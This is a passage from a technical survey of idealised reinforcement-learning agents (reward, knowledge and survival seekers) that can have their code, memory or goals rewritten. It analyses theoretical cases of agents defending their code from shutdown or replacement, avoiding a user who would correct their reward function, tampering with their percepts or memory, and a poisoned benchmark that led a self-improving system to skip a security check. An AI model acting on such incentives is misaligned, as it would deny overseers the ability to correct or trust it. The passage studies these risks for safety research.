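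The third result is that the agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. However, it can only avoid traps that it has some reason to expect, and even then it may only postpone the danger. For example, a door might have a 10 per cent chance of leading to a sealed, empty room, while 20 bits of information are available elsewhere. Opening the door first would put those 20 bits at risk, an expected loss of 2 bits, so an agent with enough time explores everything else first. It then opens the door, because it expects to gain 0.47 bits by finding out where the door leads and has no other information left to lose.

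*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) identifies a related danger for reward seekers. Under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to approach the best achievable reward in every stochastically computable environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated. To be sure that it is not missing something better, the agent has to keep trying things, including things that may be fatal. This is consistent with the 2013 result, which concerns a different objective, but it shows that a theorem about exploration can offer little protection against unknown dangers.

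### Tests in small mazes

Orseau and colleagues ran various toy experiments, and the agent behaved as they expected. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter made a more detailed comparison in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), using the AIXIjs software to run both versions of the knowledge seeker in mazes.

Each maze was a ten-by-ten grid of tiles. The agent could move in four directions or stand still, and it saw only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile was a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with 75 per cent probability at each step. The knowledge seekers did not value the reward, but its randomness made the dispenser a source of noise. Before every move, the agent simulated 600 possible futures, each six steps long. The researchers averaged the results over 50 runs for each type of agent.

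Each agent had one of two sets of hypotheses. With the narrow set, the agent knew the layout of the maze and was unsure only of the dispenser's location, which left at most 100 hypotheses. With the broad set, it had to learn the contents of each tile separately. The next table shows the percentage of reachable tiles the agents had visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

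| What the agent values | Narrow set | Broad set |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Improbable percepts, −ξ(e) | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Improbable percepts, −log ξ(e) | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

With the narrow set, all three agents stopped their deliberate exploration once they found the dispenser, because they then knew which of their hypotheses was true. The entropy seekers stayed on the dispenser, the only remaining source of surprise. The information-gain agent valued all actions equally and wandered at random, which accounts for at least part of its lead. In the same maze, the entropy seekers also collected more reward than an agent with AIXI's decision rule. Their objectives did not include reward, but the dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward.

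With the broad set, the information-gain agent had a reason to visit every tile and covered more than 90 per cent of the maze in the first 100 steps. The logarithmic entropy seeker did worst, probably because its utility has no upper limit. After 98 visits to an empty tile, it still assigned a probability of 1 in 100 to finding a dispenser there, which would have been worth 6.6 bits. The planning algorithm needs to know the range of possible utilities, so the programmers had to choose an arbitrary maximum.

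In the "Hooked on noise" test, a maze tile next to the starting position served as the television. It produced random percepts from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. Both entropy seekers stayed to observe the noise, while the information-gain agent explored normally.

That contrast confirms what the definitions imply, but the agent did not have to work out that the noisy tile was random, because its hypotheses left it nothing to learn from the tile. The hypotheses also had to be built by hand, because a complete list of mazes would have been too long even for a six-by-six grid, where walls and empty spaces alone allow about 70 billion layouts.

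The objective also had to be simplified, because computing the entropy of all the agent's beliefs about the broad set was too slow. The program instead used a substitute based on each tile's probability of being the dispenser. The agent that explored 98.8 per cent of the maze was therefore maximising an approximation to information gain that suited this maze. Even with the narrow set, where the program could compute the entropy exactly, the computation needed for planning grew with the square of the number of hypotheses. Aslanides and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of such agents depends strongly on the model class. A computable agent can thus share the ideal agent's indifference to noise, provided its designers supply hypotheses that account for the noise.

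### If an action could change the beliefs themselves

The information-gain agent is still dualistic, because its objective compares its beliefs before and after an observation on the assumption that only evidence can change them. Suppose instead that the beliefs were stored in a memory chip that the agent could reset or scramble through its actions. What follows is reasoned from the definitions and has not been proved.

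If the agent still had a complete record of its history and computed its gains from that record, a reset would achieve nothing, because it could work out its old beliefs again and would learn nothing new from a card it had already read. If the agent has no other record and scores itself by whatever distribution is in the chip, its behaviour depends on how it measures the change in that distribution.

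One option is to count the drop in entropy, as in the definition above. By forgetting the card, the agent would then lose exactly as much as it could gain by reading it again, so it would have no reason to forget. But in front of the cabinet, it could write a probability of 1 for three white marbles straight into the chip and gain 3 bits in one step, whereas opening the drawers would take three steps. Unlike the reward seeker with its box, this agent would end up with a false belief, seven times out of eight.

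Another option is to count the size of the change in beliefs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones. In ordinary learning, this has the same expected value as the drop in entropy, but it is never negative, so forgetting would count as a gain too. If reading a smudged card moves the agent from even odds to 99 per cent confidence, that counts as 0.92 bits. Resetting the belief to even odds would count as 2.33 bits. The agent could read and forget the same card for ever and gain about 3.2 bits every two steps, more than the entropy seeker ever got from the fair coin.

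Both forms of cheating require the agent to value a future step by the beliefs it will hold then. If it used its present beliefs instead, rereading the card would be worthless, because it already expects to see the same number. Orseau's argument that an agent cannot fake knowledge assumes that the agent uses its present beliefs. In the dualistic framework, both ways of valuing the future give the same result, since the later agent knows everything the earlier one knew. They differ once something can erase what the agent knows, and Orseau told MIRI that agents would generally have difficulty noticing such changes to their memory.

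## Agents whose code and memory can be rewritten

Orseau and Ring removed AIXI's protections one at a time. In 2011 they let the environment read the agent's code, and then also change it. In 2012 they did the same with its memory. For the work on code, they added to the four agents they had tested with the delusion box a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its program intact.

### Code that the environment can read

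Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, split the agent into two parts. One is its code c, a text of perhaps tens of kilobytes that exists in the real world. The other is a code executor E, which they call fictional because it can finish any computation instantly, even an infinite one. At each step, the executor runs the current code on the history and outputs an action together with the code to run next:

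$$\langle a_t, c_t\rangle = E(c_{t-1}, h)$$

A self-modifying agent cannot assume, as AIXI does, that its present program will make every later decision. Its initial program therefore scores each pair of action and successor by what that successor would go on to do:

$$v(h,\langle a,c\rangle)=\sum_o \rho(o\mid ha)\,\big[\,w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\,\big]$$

Here h′ is the history after action a and observation o, w is the weight of that future step, and c(h′) is what the successor would choose at that point. The present program's utility function u scores the successor's choices. Everitt and colleagues later examined this arrangement in detail.

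The ability to change its own program makes no difference to an agent as long as the environment has no access to the code, because the agent can simulate any better program and copy its actions without installing it. Hibbard considers it reasonable to require a strict gain before an agent changes its program, since otherwise the change is wasted effort.

Once the environment can read the agent's code, it can reward the agent for *being* a certain program, so copying is no longer enough. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Simpleton Gambit. A Nobel Prize winner whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal for ever, but as intelligent as a stone. The operation has a small chance of going wrong. For an agent, it means replacing its code with a "simpleton" that takes the same action at every step. The promised benefit depends on what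 the agent wants.

| Agent | What it gets as a simpleton | Does the learning agent accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The maximum reward at every step | Yes, at the latest when the probability of a genuine offer exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is its average reward otherwise |
| Goal-seeking | A goal it cannot reach in any other way | Yes, once that probability exceeds 1/2 |
| Prediction-seeking | Easily predictable observations instead of highly complex ones | Unclear |
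| Knowledge-seeking | Highly complex observations instead of very simple ones | Yes, once it has little left to learn otherwise |
| Survival | Nothing, since any change of code means zero utility | No |

The reward seeker's threshold is the same as for the delusion box, because the two arguments compare the same bounds. The goal seeker accepts the offer only for some goals, since there may be no environment in which reaching a given goal depends on self-modification. The prediction seeker is a doubtful case because it would make only a limited number of errors anyway. By the time it understands its environment well enough to believe the offer, it may already be predicting well.

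The gambit also undermines asymptotic optimality, which compares a learner with an agent that knows the environment, given the same history. A self-modifying learner could meet this standard by turning itself into a simpleton at the first step. The informed agent would share that history, so it would be a simpleton too, and the two would match from then on.

Orseau and Ring therefore count every mistake an agent makes after modifying itself against it, comparing it with an informed agent that stays intact. By that standard, no reward seeker is optimal in every environment. An agent that always refuses modification loses out when the offer is genuine, while one that ever accepts may have been tricked into a change that leaves it not intelligent enough to recover. They looked for a definition of optimality that avoids these problems but did not find one.

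The knowledge seeker's acceptance matters most for the question of self-delusion. Suppose it has opened every drawer of its cabinet, and the scientist offers to open another with ten drawers, each holding a black or a white marble, but only in front of a simpleton. The agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the scientist is honest. If it declines, it will learn nothing more, so the weight ρ(h) of the environments still possible stays at its current level, taken here as 1. If it accepts, there is a 90 per cent chance that the weight falls to 0.9, because the agent has found that the scientist lied, and a 10 per cent chance that it falls to about 0.0001. The expected weight after accepting is 0.81, which is lower than 1, so the agent accepts.

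The marbles are real, so this is not self-delusion, but the simpleton could draw no conclusion from them. The utility function −ρ(h) measures how many environments the record rules out, whether or not anyone can still interpret it. Such an agent values evidence and protects its own understanding only when that helps it collect more. The information-gain version would presumably decline if the complex observations were mere noise, but its score also comes from the history, so an offer of real information should tempt it in the same way.

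### Code that the environment can rewrite

In the second half of their paper on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau let the environment change the code as well as read it. The agent's action now has three components: a program for the box, an ordinary action, and a proposal for its own next code. The environment returns an observation o″ and the code c that will actually run, which may differ from the proposal. The initial program reads, in essence:

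$$v(h,a)=\sum_{\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(\langle o'',c\rangle\mid ha)\,\big[\,w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\,\big]$$

The sum runs over codes as well as observations, so the agent takes into account that its own code may be replaced. Its program describes how the executor will run whatever code it finds in the agent's place, and the agent's current code is only one possibility. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that going through a door would leave the agent with a program that makes it stand still. In valuing the door, the agent gives 95 per cent of the weight to its own later plans and 5 per cent to standing still.

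Ring and Orseau call agents whose code and memory can be rewritten "mortal". An agent outside the world can also expect to die. AIXI's probabilities for its next percept may add up to less than 1, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter argue in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the shortfall can naturally represent the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. On their account, death means that the agent's percepts stop, whereas another program may carry on in the place of Ring and Orseau's agents.

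The survival agent's utility is 1 at every step when its code is the original, and 0 otherwise. It benefits from learning about threats, as long as learning is safe. But according to Statement 5, it will stop exploring in some environments. In one example, one action leaves the agent alone and another deletes its program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent gives this environment enough weight, it never tries the second action again. If that action later turned on a shield that protects its code, the agent would not find out.

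Statement 6 is that a reward seeker with a delusion box becomes a survival agent. It depends on a special case in which the agent's code can only be the original program or a simpleton. The simpleton always takes the same action, proposes itself as the next code and sets the box to show zero. The true reward also appears in the rest of the observation, which the agent can leave unaltered.

In this setting, an intact agent that knows its environment sets its reward to 1 at every step, while a simpleton receives 0. The reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility function, which is 1 exactly when the code is intact. The agent also has the same horizon as the survival agent, so the two behave identically. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would behave similarly and become identical in the limit, but they give no proof.

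The result depends largely on the simpleton receiving zero reward. In the gambit, the same reward seeker gives up its code because the simpleton receives the maximum reward. The agent would also have no reason to resist a replacement program that kept setting the box to 1. The special case therefore supports only the claim that a reward seeker will defend its code when losing it would reduce its reward. That is still worrying, since most ways of damaging or switching off a program would presumably end its supply of reward.

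The other two deluding agents face a harder choice, because they have to replace their observations and so cannot watch for danger. The goal seeker might first reach a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might pursue its goal without the box, if that is not too dangerous. For the prediction seeker, Ring and Orseau use another special case, in which the simpleton lets the true observations through and so makes many prediction errors. The agent again has reason to stay intact, but to live longer it needs information about the world, and any information it did not expect counts as an error.

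Statement 7 is that the optimal knowledge seeker does not reduce to a survival agent. To make the argument clearer, Ring and Orseau replace the knowledge seeker with a related "surprise-seeking" agent, which scores 1 whenever its input differs from its prediction. They assume that a modified agent receives only a predictable 0. The agent therefore needs an intact program to be surprised, but it must also seek out new inputs, because it could survive in a room where nothing happens and never be surprised.

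The argument is sound for the stand-in, but its conclusion is limited. Other agents also need more than survival, including an honest reward seeker that has no box and must work for its reward. The argument does not show whether the knowledge seeker leaves the box alone. For that, Ring and Orseau still rely on Statement 4, which they argued for before they let anything alter the agent. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption about the predictable 0, which gives the knowledge seeker a reason to protect its intelligence. It would have a reason to surrender that intelligence if a simpleton received complex observations instead, as the gambit promises.

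### How little an agent can know about its past

Orseau and Ring's 2012 paper "Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents" keeps the agent's code fixed to study memory separately. At each step, the environment gives the agent its entire memory. Without tampering, this is the previous memory plus one new action and observation, but an environment that tampers can return anything. The agents do not consider that their memory may have been altered, and they act on what it contains.

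In principle, the agent can detect some forgeries by computing what it would have done at each point in the record, given the observations up to then. If the record shows a different action, the record is false. But an environment can avoid this test by deleting the end of the record. Suppose it lets ten steps pass, deletes the last five, changes the final remaining observation, then continues, repeating this every ten steps. After 1,000 steps it has altered the memory about 100 times, and the agent has a record of about 500 steps in which every action is one it would have taken. The environment has also obtained the agent's responses to both versions of events.

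Orseau and Ring next require the record to have the right length, since a reliable clock would expose missing steps. Even then, an environment can deceive the prediction seeker and the reward seeker any number of times. Suppose one world always shows the prediction seeker a 0 and another always shows it a 1. In each, the agent's behaviour eventually becomes regular enough for a computer program to reproduce. A third environment can then fabricate either history in full, including the actions the agent would have taken, and switch between them, so that the agent remembers only zeros at one step and only ones at the next. The reward seeker can be deceived in the same way because in some environments it stops exploring and settles into a computable routine.

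Encryption would not reliably help, because the environment might not let the agent write to its own memory. Orseau told MIRI that obfuscation can only delay people who hack memories, even in a natural brain.

The knowledge seeker does better. Orseau and Ring argue that no environment can alter this agent's memory more than finitely many times and still leave a record of the right length that passes the test. To forge such a record, the environment would have to predict the agent's actions. If it could always do so, some possible world would differ from the real one only in what follows the actions the agent does not take. The agent would never tell the two worlds apart, which contradicts the convergence theorem Orseau proved for it in 2011.

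Orseau and Ring caution that an environment might transform a genuine record into a false one without predicting anything, for example by swapping some symbols for others. They rule out swapping every 0 and 1, because the agent's first action is always the same, but they do not rule out every such transformation. The convergence theorem also applies to an agent with a secure memory. The result limits only the number of forgeries that would pass the test. An environment can keep altering the record after that, and the unsuspecting agent will keep acting on it. The finite number may also be large, and even one alteration can do serious damage, since it can replace everything the agent remembers.

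### Why a forgetful agent needs dice

AIXI never needs to act at random, because a failed action enters its history, and the changed history can lead to a different choice next time. Orseau and Ring prove that an agent may need to act at random when the environment controls its memory.

Their environment gives the agent the same memory after its first and second actions, and notes the second action. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does something different, and otherwise no reward and the same memory again. A deterministic agent chooses the same action every time it has the same memory, so it never receives anything. An agent that picks at random between two actions receives an average of 0.5 per step. With ten actions, the average would be 0.9. (The paper gives the average as one divided by the number of actions, which is correct only for two.)

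Orseau and Ring compare this to game theory, where a predictable player can do worse than one who randomises. The proof concerns reward, but a deterministic knowledge seeker would also fail in the same environment, because it would repeat one experiment forever, with no memory of having done it before, and never see what the other actions do.

An agent that knew its memory might be false would face a further difficulty. It could not even be sure how many steps it had lived. To choose an action, it would have to work out how it will act later with some new memory, and that later self would have to consider all the pasts that could have led there, including the present choice. This leads to an infinite regress. Orseau and Ring avoid it by treating every sequence of past actions as equally likely. They assign a memory m the probability

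$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_{\substack{t,\;a_{1:t},\;q\\ q(a_{1:t})_t=m}} w_q\,\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma\,|A|^{t}}$$

The sum covers every combination of environment q, time t and action sequence that would leave the agent with exactly this memory. Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment q, |A| is the number of possible actions, and the factors $\gamma_t$, which sum to Γ, give less weight to later times.

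Suppose an agent finds a thousand ones in its memory. It may have lived a thousand steps in a world that adds a one at each step, or it may be in a world that sets its memory to these same thousand ones at every step, however long it has lived. With one natural choice of time weights, the two explanations are equally probable. Orseau and Ring suggest that their formula may be the best hope, but that there may be no perfect way to assign such probabilities.

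### A forged record as a source of knowledge

An altered memory can mislead any agent about the world, but it can also change a knowledge seeker's utility. That utility is −ρ of the whole record, with each observation evaluated given the actions that preceded it, so a change to any entry can raise or lower the utility. A reward seeker's utility depends only on the latest observation.

Suppose the agent programs its delusion box to show twenty marbles in colours it has chosen. Given the command in the agent's record, the display was certain to appear, so it rules out no possibilities and the utility stays at −1. Suppose the environment then replaces that command with an entry for opening twenty real drawers. If all arrangements of marbles were equally likely, the same display now has a probability of about one in a million, and the utility rises almost to 0. The agent therefore appears to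 have learned 20 bits about the world, although it has learned nothing.

Orseau and Ring do not discuss whether a knowledge seeker would bring this about on purpose, but their value formula for agents aware of tampering applies the utility function to the memory itself. If that function is −ρ, an agent that knew how to get its command replaced would have a reason to do so. Merely forgetting would not help it, since a shorter record rules out fewer environments. The agent would therefore guard its memory against erasure but welcome a forgery that made the record look more informative.

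If utility depended on what had really happened, forging the memory would add no utility. An agent could plan on that basis as long as its memory was accurate. After its memory was altered, though, it would have to plan from the forged record and would believe it had already opened the twenty drawers.

### The executor outside the world

Agents whose code and memory can be rewritten are still partly dualistic. In "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence", Orseau and Ring describe an agent whose code and memory are both accessible to the environment. Such an agent can, in principle, predict that humans will give it new sensors or more efficient code, which AIXI cannot. But the environment can also treat agents differently based on their code, which creates a new kind of discrimination. For every reward seeker, there is an environment that gives no reward to an agent with that code and the maximum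 reward to every other agent, so no reward seeker can do as well as all other agents in every environment.

An oracle of unlimited speed, separate from the machine that computes the environment, still runs the code. Hibbard notes that the agent in the 2011 work can change its program but not the hardware that executes it. In the 2011 design, the executor also holds the definitions of the prior, the utility function and the horizon, so new code can stop using them but cannot corrupt them. Two of the five separation assumptions, outside computation and logical omniscience, therefore remain.

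The agent's hypotheses also remain partly limited. A computable environment can store the agent's code, compare it with another text and overwrite it, and the environment in Statement 5 does only this. A computable environment cannot in general work out what the code will do, because only the oracle can run it.

The knowledge seeker has an advantage over forgers because it has an oracle and its environment does not, which makes its actions unpredictable. If an ordinary computer in the world ran the agent, anyone with a copy of the program and enough computing power could calculate its actions and forge a record that passed the test. Acting at random would make prediction harder, but the agent could not then check a remembered action by recomputing it. Orseau and Ring leave open how it could check its history instead. They raise the same difficulty for an agent whose code can also change,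 since the program that took a remembered action may not be the one checking it.

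## When an agent may rewrite its own goals

An agent that can edit its own program can presumably also edit the part that defines its goal. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would leave its goal alone, because future versions that share the goal are more likely to achieve it. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues worked out which agents this argument applies to, and found two kinds that it doesn't apply to.

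In their model, every action has two parts. One part acts on the world, like a chess move. The other selects what will control the agent at the next step, which is a policy in one version of the model and a utility function in the other:

$$a_t=(\check a_t,\,\pi_{t+1})\qquad\text{or}\qquad a_t=(\check a_t,\,u_{t+1})$$

The agent stays unchanged by selecting the policy or utility function it already has. Learning does not count as self-modification, because a policy already specifies how the agent will act on whatever it might learn.

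The two versions are nearly equivalent. A new utility function changes the agent's behaviour, because the agent then acts on the new goal. Conversely, any ordinary policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy would have taken. The agent selects policies by name, for example as program texts, but not every policy can have a name. A policy maps histories to actions, and actions now include choices of policy, so there are always more policies than names.

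### Three ways to value the future

Whether the agent uses this power well depends on which utility function scores the future and which policy the agent expects to follow later. Everitt and colleagues compare three combinations of these. Let h′ be the history after the action and the next percept, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that each step counts γ times as much as the one before.

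$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & Q=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & Q=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & Q=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\,]
\end{aligned}$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent scores the whole future by its present utility function, but expects its present policy to keep choosing its actions whatever successor it installs. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but expects the successor to choose the later actions. Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agents were realistic in this sense. According to Everitt and colleagues, agents built on the dualistic assumption are typically ignorant, because they assume that no action can affect the agent itself.

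Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with a constant 1. Suppose that each step is a whole game, γ is 0.9, and the agent averages a reward of 0.6 per game as long as it tries to win. A successor with constant utility has no reason to prefer one move to another and averages 0.1.

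| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of swapping it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent swaps its goal because a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to keep playing well either way. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it counts 0.6 for the current game and only 0.9 for all the games its successor would play.

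The first two rows are instances of general theorems. Whatever a hedonistic agent's original goal, it is optimal for the agent to replace its utility function with a constant 1. It may then care only about staying switched on to enjoy its utility, or it may care about nothing. Everitt and colleagues leave open when each would happen. An ignorant agent is indifferent between successors, so it may damage itself by accident.

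A hedonistic swap resembles the use of a delusion box, but it changes the utility function, not the percepts. Being realistic protects an agent only against the swap. The realistic chess player will not set its utility to 1, but it may well alter the chess program to report a win every time, because its unaltered utility function would count those reports as wins.

### Why a realistic agent keeps its goal

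The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function.

The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal, and consider a successor that would choose badly after some possible percept. The current policy would do strictly better after that percept and at least as well after all the others. Because the agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, the successor has a lower expected value, and an optimal agent will not install it. Any policy the agent does install is therefore optimal, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

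This comparison works only if the choice of successor affects nothing except later decisions. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume *modification independence*, meaning that neither the probability of a percept nor the utility of a history depends on how the agent has changed itself. The Simpleton Gambit violates this assumption because the scientist rewards the agent for having a particular program. In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues mention that the assumption could also fail if an agent rewrote its goal to convince others that it would cooperate, or to learn something from its user's reaction.

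The theorem allows harmless changes, such as faster code. A successor may even contain bad instructions, as long as they apply only to situations that never arise. Hibbard proved in 2012 that an agent that would change its policy only for a strict gain will not change it. The newer theorem drops that condition and covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

Everitt and colleagues summarise their results by saying that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. The "only if" is too strong. An ignorant agent, which does not anticipate those consequences, may harm itself but does not have to, and Hibbard's rule of changing only for a strict gain would protect it too. The rule requires the agent to recognise when it is modifying itself. In the model it always can, because modifications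 are a separate part of the action. When a rover damages its computer by driving into a rock, the modification is not separate from the driving. Everitt and colleagues name this separation as the next assumption to relax.

"Harmless" also means harmless to the agent's initial goal, which may be the wrong one. In a gridworld from the reward-tampering paper, the designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Meeting the user would correct the error, so a realistic agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though its present policy will stay in charge, as the ignorant agent does, has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds. This indifference counted as a defect in 2016, but it is an advantage when designers may need to correct the goal.

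If the designers of a realistic agent make it try random actions now and then so that it keeps learning, it may also delete that part of its program, because random actions usually lower its expected utility. A knowledge seeker has less need for random actions, since exploring is already its goal.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what any successor would do. A universal agent knows this because it is logically omniscient, but an ordinary program cannot always find out. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no procedure that always finishes can accept all the rewrites that improve a program and reject all the others. For any procedure that always finishes, someone could write a candidate that runs the procedure on its own code, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected.

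An agent could still protect its goal by refusing every rewrite it is unsure about. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, does this by rewriting itself only after proving that the change is beneficial, so it misses some improvements. Testing each candidate rewrite for a limited time makes the decision computable, but Moser and colleagues constructed a chain of rewrites in which the test score rises at every step while true performance falls.

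### Small errors of choice can grow

Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent always picks the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens if the agent's choices are only nearly the best. Their ε-optimiser falls short of the best possible total discounted utility by at most ε. If each step yields at most 1 unit of utility, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

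A tiny shortfall now can stand for a large one later, because discounting shrinks the future. Seen from step 1, a loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent may accept it if this is no more than ε. The expected loss at step t can therefore be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where the second term is the ceiling, meaning everything there is to lose. Take ε = 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the bound grows tenfold about every 22 steps and reaches its ceiling of 10 after about 66. With γ = 0.99, it grows tenfold about every 229 steps and reaches its ceiling of 100 after about 916.

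Tětek and colleagues give an example that comes close to this bound. One action always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. The agent's initial program takes the good action and switches the agent to a second program, which switches it to a third, and so on. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the first 66 programs take the good action and all later ones take the bad one. Measured from step 1, this plan's value is about 0.0096 below the optimum, which is within the tolerance, but from step 67 on the agent earns no reward at all.

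A fixed program could also be written to behave badly from step 67 onwards. The comparison excludes such programs because it requires a program to stay within ε of the best in every situation it might face. The initial program in the example meets this standard, since it would take the good action whenever it was restored. But by step 67 it has been replaced, and its distant successors need not meet the standard.

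Large losses can also come early, provided they are rare. Suppose one first percept has a probability of 0.001, and the agent installs a successor that takes the bad action forever if it sees that percept. With γ = 0.9, the loss in that case is 9, but the expected loss is only 0.009. This is why the bound applies to the average over possible histories. (In the paper's version, the successor takes the bad action after the common percept, which must be a slip.) Setting ε to zero recovers the 2016 theorem, except possibly after percepts to which the agent gave zero probability.

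By contrast, an agent with slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or the wrong discount factor may still plan perfectly given those mistakes. The 2016 theorem then applies from the agent's point of view, so its successors act on the same mistakes and add no new ones. The next table compares the worst cases for ε = 0.01, where the error in utility or in the probabilities is at most 0.01 at each step.

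| Imperfection | Loss bound, γ = 0.9 (ceiling 10) | Loss bound, γ = 0.99 (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 0.01 at first, 10 after about 66 steps | 0.01 at first, 100 after about 916 steps |
| Utility function | 0.2 throughout | 2 throughout |
| Beliefs | 1.7 throughout | 99.5 throughout |

A loss that stays constant can still be large. For example, an agent might receive a reward of 1 per step until an accident ends all reward. One action is safe and the other carries a 2 per cent risk of an accident at each step, but the agent believes that both carry a 1 per cent risk, so it has no reason to prefer the safe one. With γ = 0.99, always choosing the dangerous action loses about two-thirds of the attainable 100. A wrong discount factor can do as much harm. An agent that uses 0.9 prefers seven steps of reward followed by nothing to seven steps of nothing followed by reward for ever,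 since it values the two at about 5.2 and 4.8. If the correct factor is 0.99, their values are about 6.8 and 93.2.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will perform this badly. Their measure also evaluates losses from the standpoint of people living at step t. Someone who discounted the future at the agent's rate and judged everything from step 1 would never lose more than ε. The growth matters if designers care about the distant future and discount it only because planning that far ahead takes too much computing. In their conference slides, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit" and ask for alternatives.

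They also assume that nobody outside corrects the agent, which lets it drift but excludes a possible remedy. In current systems, correction can fail too. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a system that edits both an agent and its own procedure for improving that agent. A poisoned benchmark led the system to add an instruction to skip a security check, and later versions inherited the instruction even after further development on a clean benchmark. The error persisted across rewrites, but the experiment did not show it growing at the rate Tětek and colleagues derived.

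Both theoretical papers keep the agent outside the world in one important respect, because it modifies itself through special actions, separate from those that affect the environment. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that their agent is dualistic, and add that it may not even be possible to define self-modification without a boundary between agent and environment. An agent changes its successor when it persuades its operator to retrain it, but also, to a smaller degree, when it merely gives the operator an idea. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about Emmy, for whom a future self is just another part of the environment. She has to decide if she can trust whatever comes after her, whether or not it counts as herself.

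### A knowledge seeker that can edit itself

Everitt and colleagues include the knowledge seeker among the agents their framework covers, giving it the utility function u(h) = 1 − ρ(h), whose values lie between 0 and 1. A realistic knowledge seeker that plans perfectly will not replace this function with a constant 1, because its successor would then have no reason to keep exploring. This conclusion comes from applying the definitions, and neither paper derives it.

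Modification independence is a riskier assumption for a knowledge seeker than for most agents. If people react in revealing ways when it edits its goal, the edit serves as an experiment, which gives the agent a reason to make it. Where the assumption does hold, the theorem implies that the agent will keep the flaws in its goal as well as the strengths. For example, the entropy-seeking version would refuse an upgrade to the information-gain version if it expected the new agent to switch off the noisy television, because its present utility function would count the unseen static as a loss.

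Imperfect planning undermines this agent quickly. Suppose it can learn one bit at every step. After ten bits, ρ(h) is 1/1,024. Since ρ(h) never rises as the history grows, the agent then scores at least 0.999 at every step, whatever it does. With γ = 0.9, further learning can add less than 10/1,024, or about 0.0098, to its total discounted score. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 may therefore hand over to a program that learns nothing, or to one that watches films in the delusion box. This can happen without errors building up first, and an equally imperfect agent that could not modify itself might stop learning at the same point.

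A utility function that assigned a value of 1 to every new bit would remove this weakness, because the eleventh bit would count as much as the first. But the agent would face the growing losses that Tětek and colleagues describe. In a world with unlimited things to learn, it could gain a bit at each of the first 66 steps and then install a successor that never learned anything again.

Neither model lets the agent alter its beliefs. Its actions can select a policy or a utility function, but the distribution ρ that predicts percepts is the same at every step. In Tětek and colleagues' version ρ may be wrong, but no action can change it. For a chess player, ρ is only part of the agent, but for a knowledge seeker it is also part of the goal, because it appears in the utility function. A knowledge seeker can rewrite the copy of ρ used for scoring, since that amounts to a new utility function, but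 not the copy used for prediction. A hedonistic knowledge seeker would rewrite the scoring copy, choosing a distribution that made its record look as improbable as possible, and a realistic one would not.

Suppose actions could replace ρ entirely. If the agent kept using its current ρ to predict and score the future, a new ρ would matter only by changing its successor's decisions. Rewriting beliefs would then be another way of changing the policy, and the 2016 proof would cover it. If the agent instead scored the future by whatever beliefs it would hold then, it would be hedonistic about its beliefs, and it could cheat in the ways already described for beliefs stored in an editable chip. The nearest published result, by Everitt and colleagues on rewards computed from beliefs, suggests the same, but it concerns a fixed task, and they left intrinsic objectives, such as curiosity, to future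 work.

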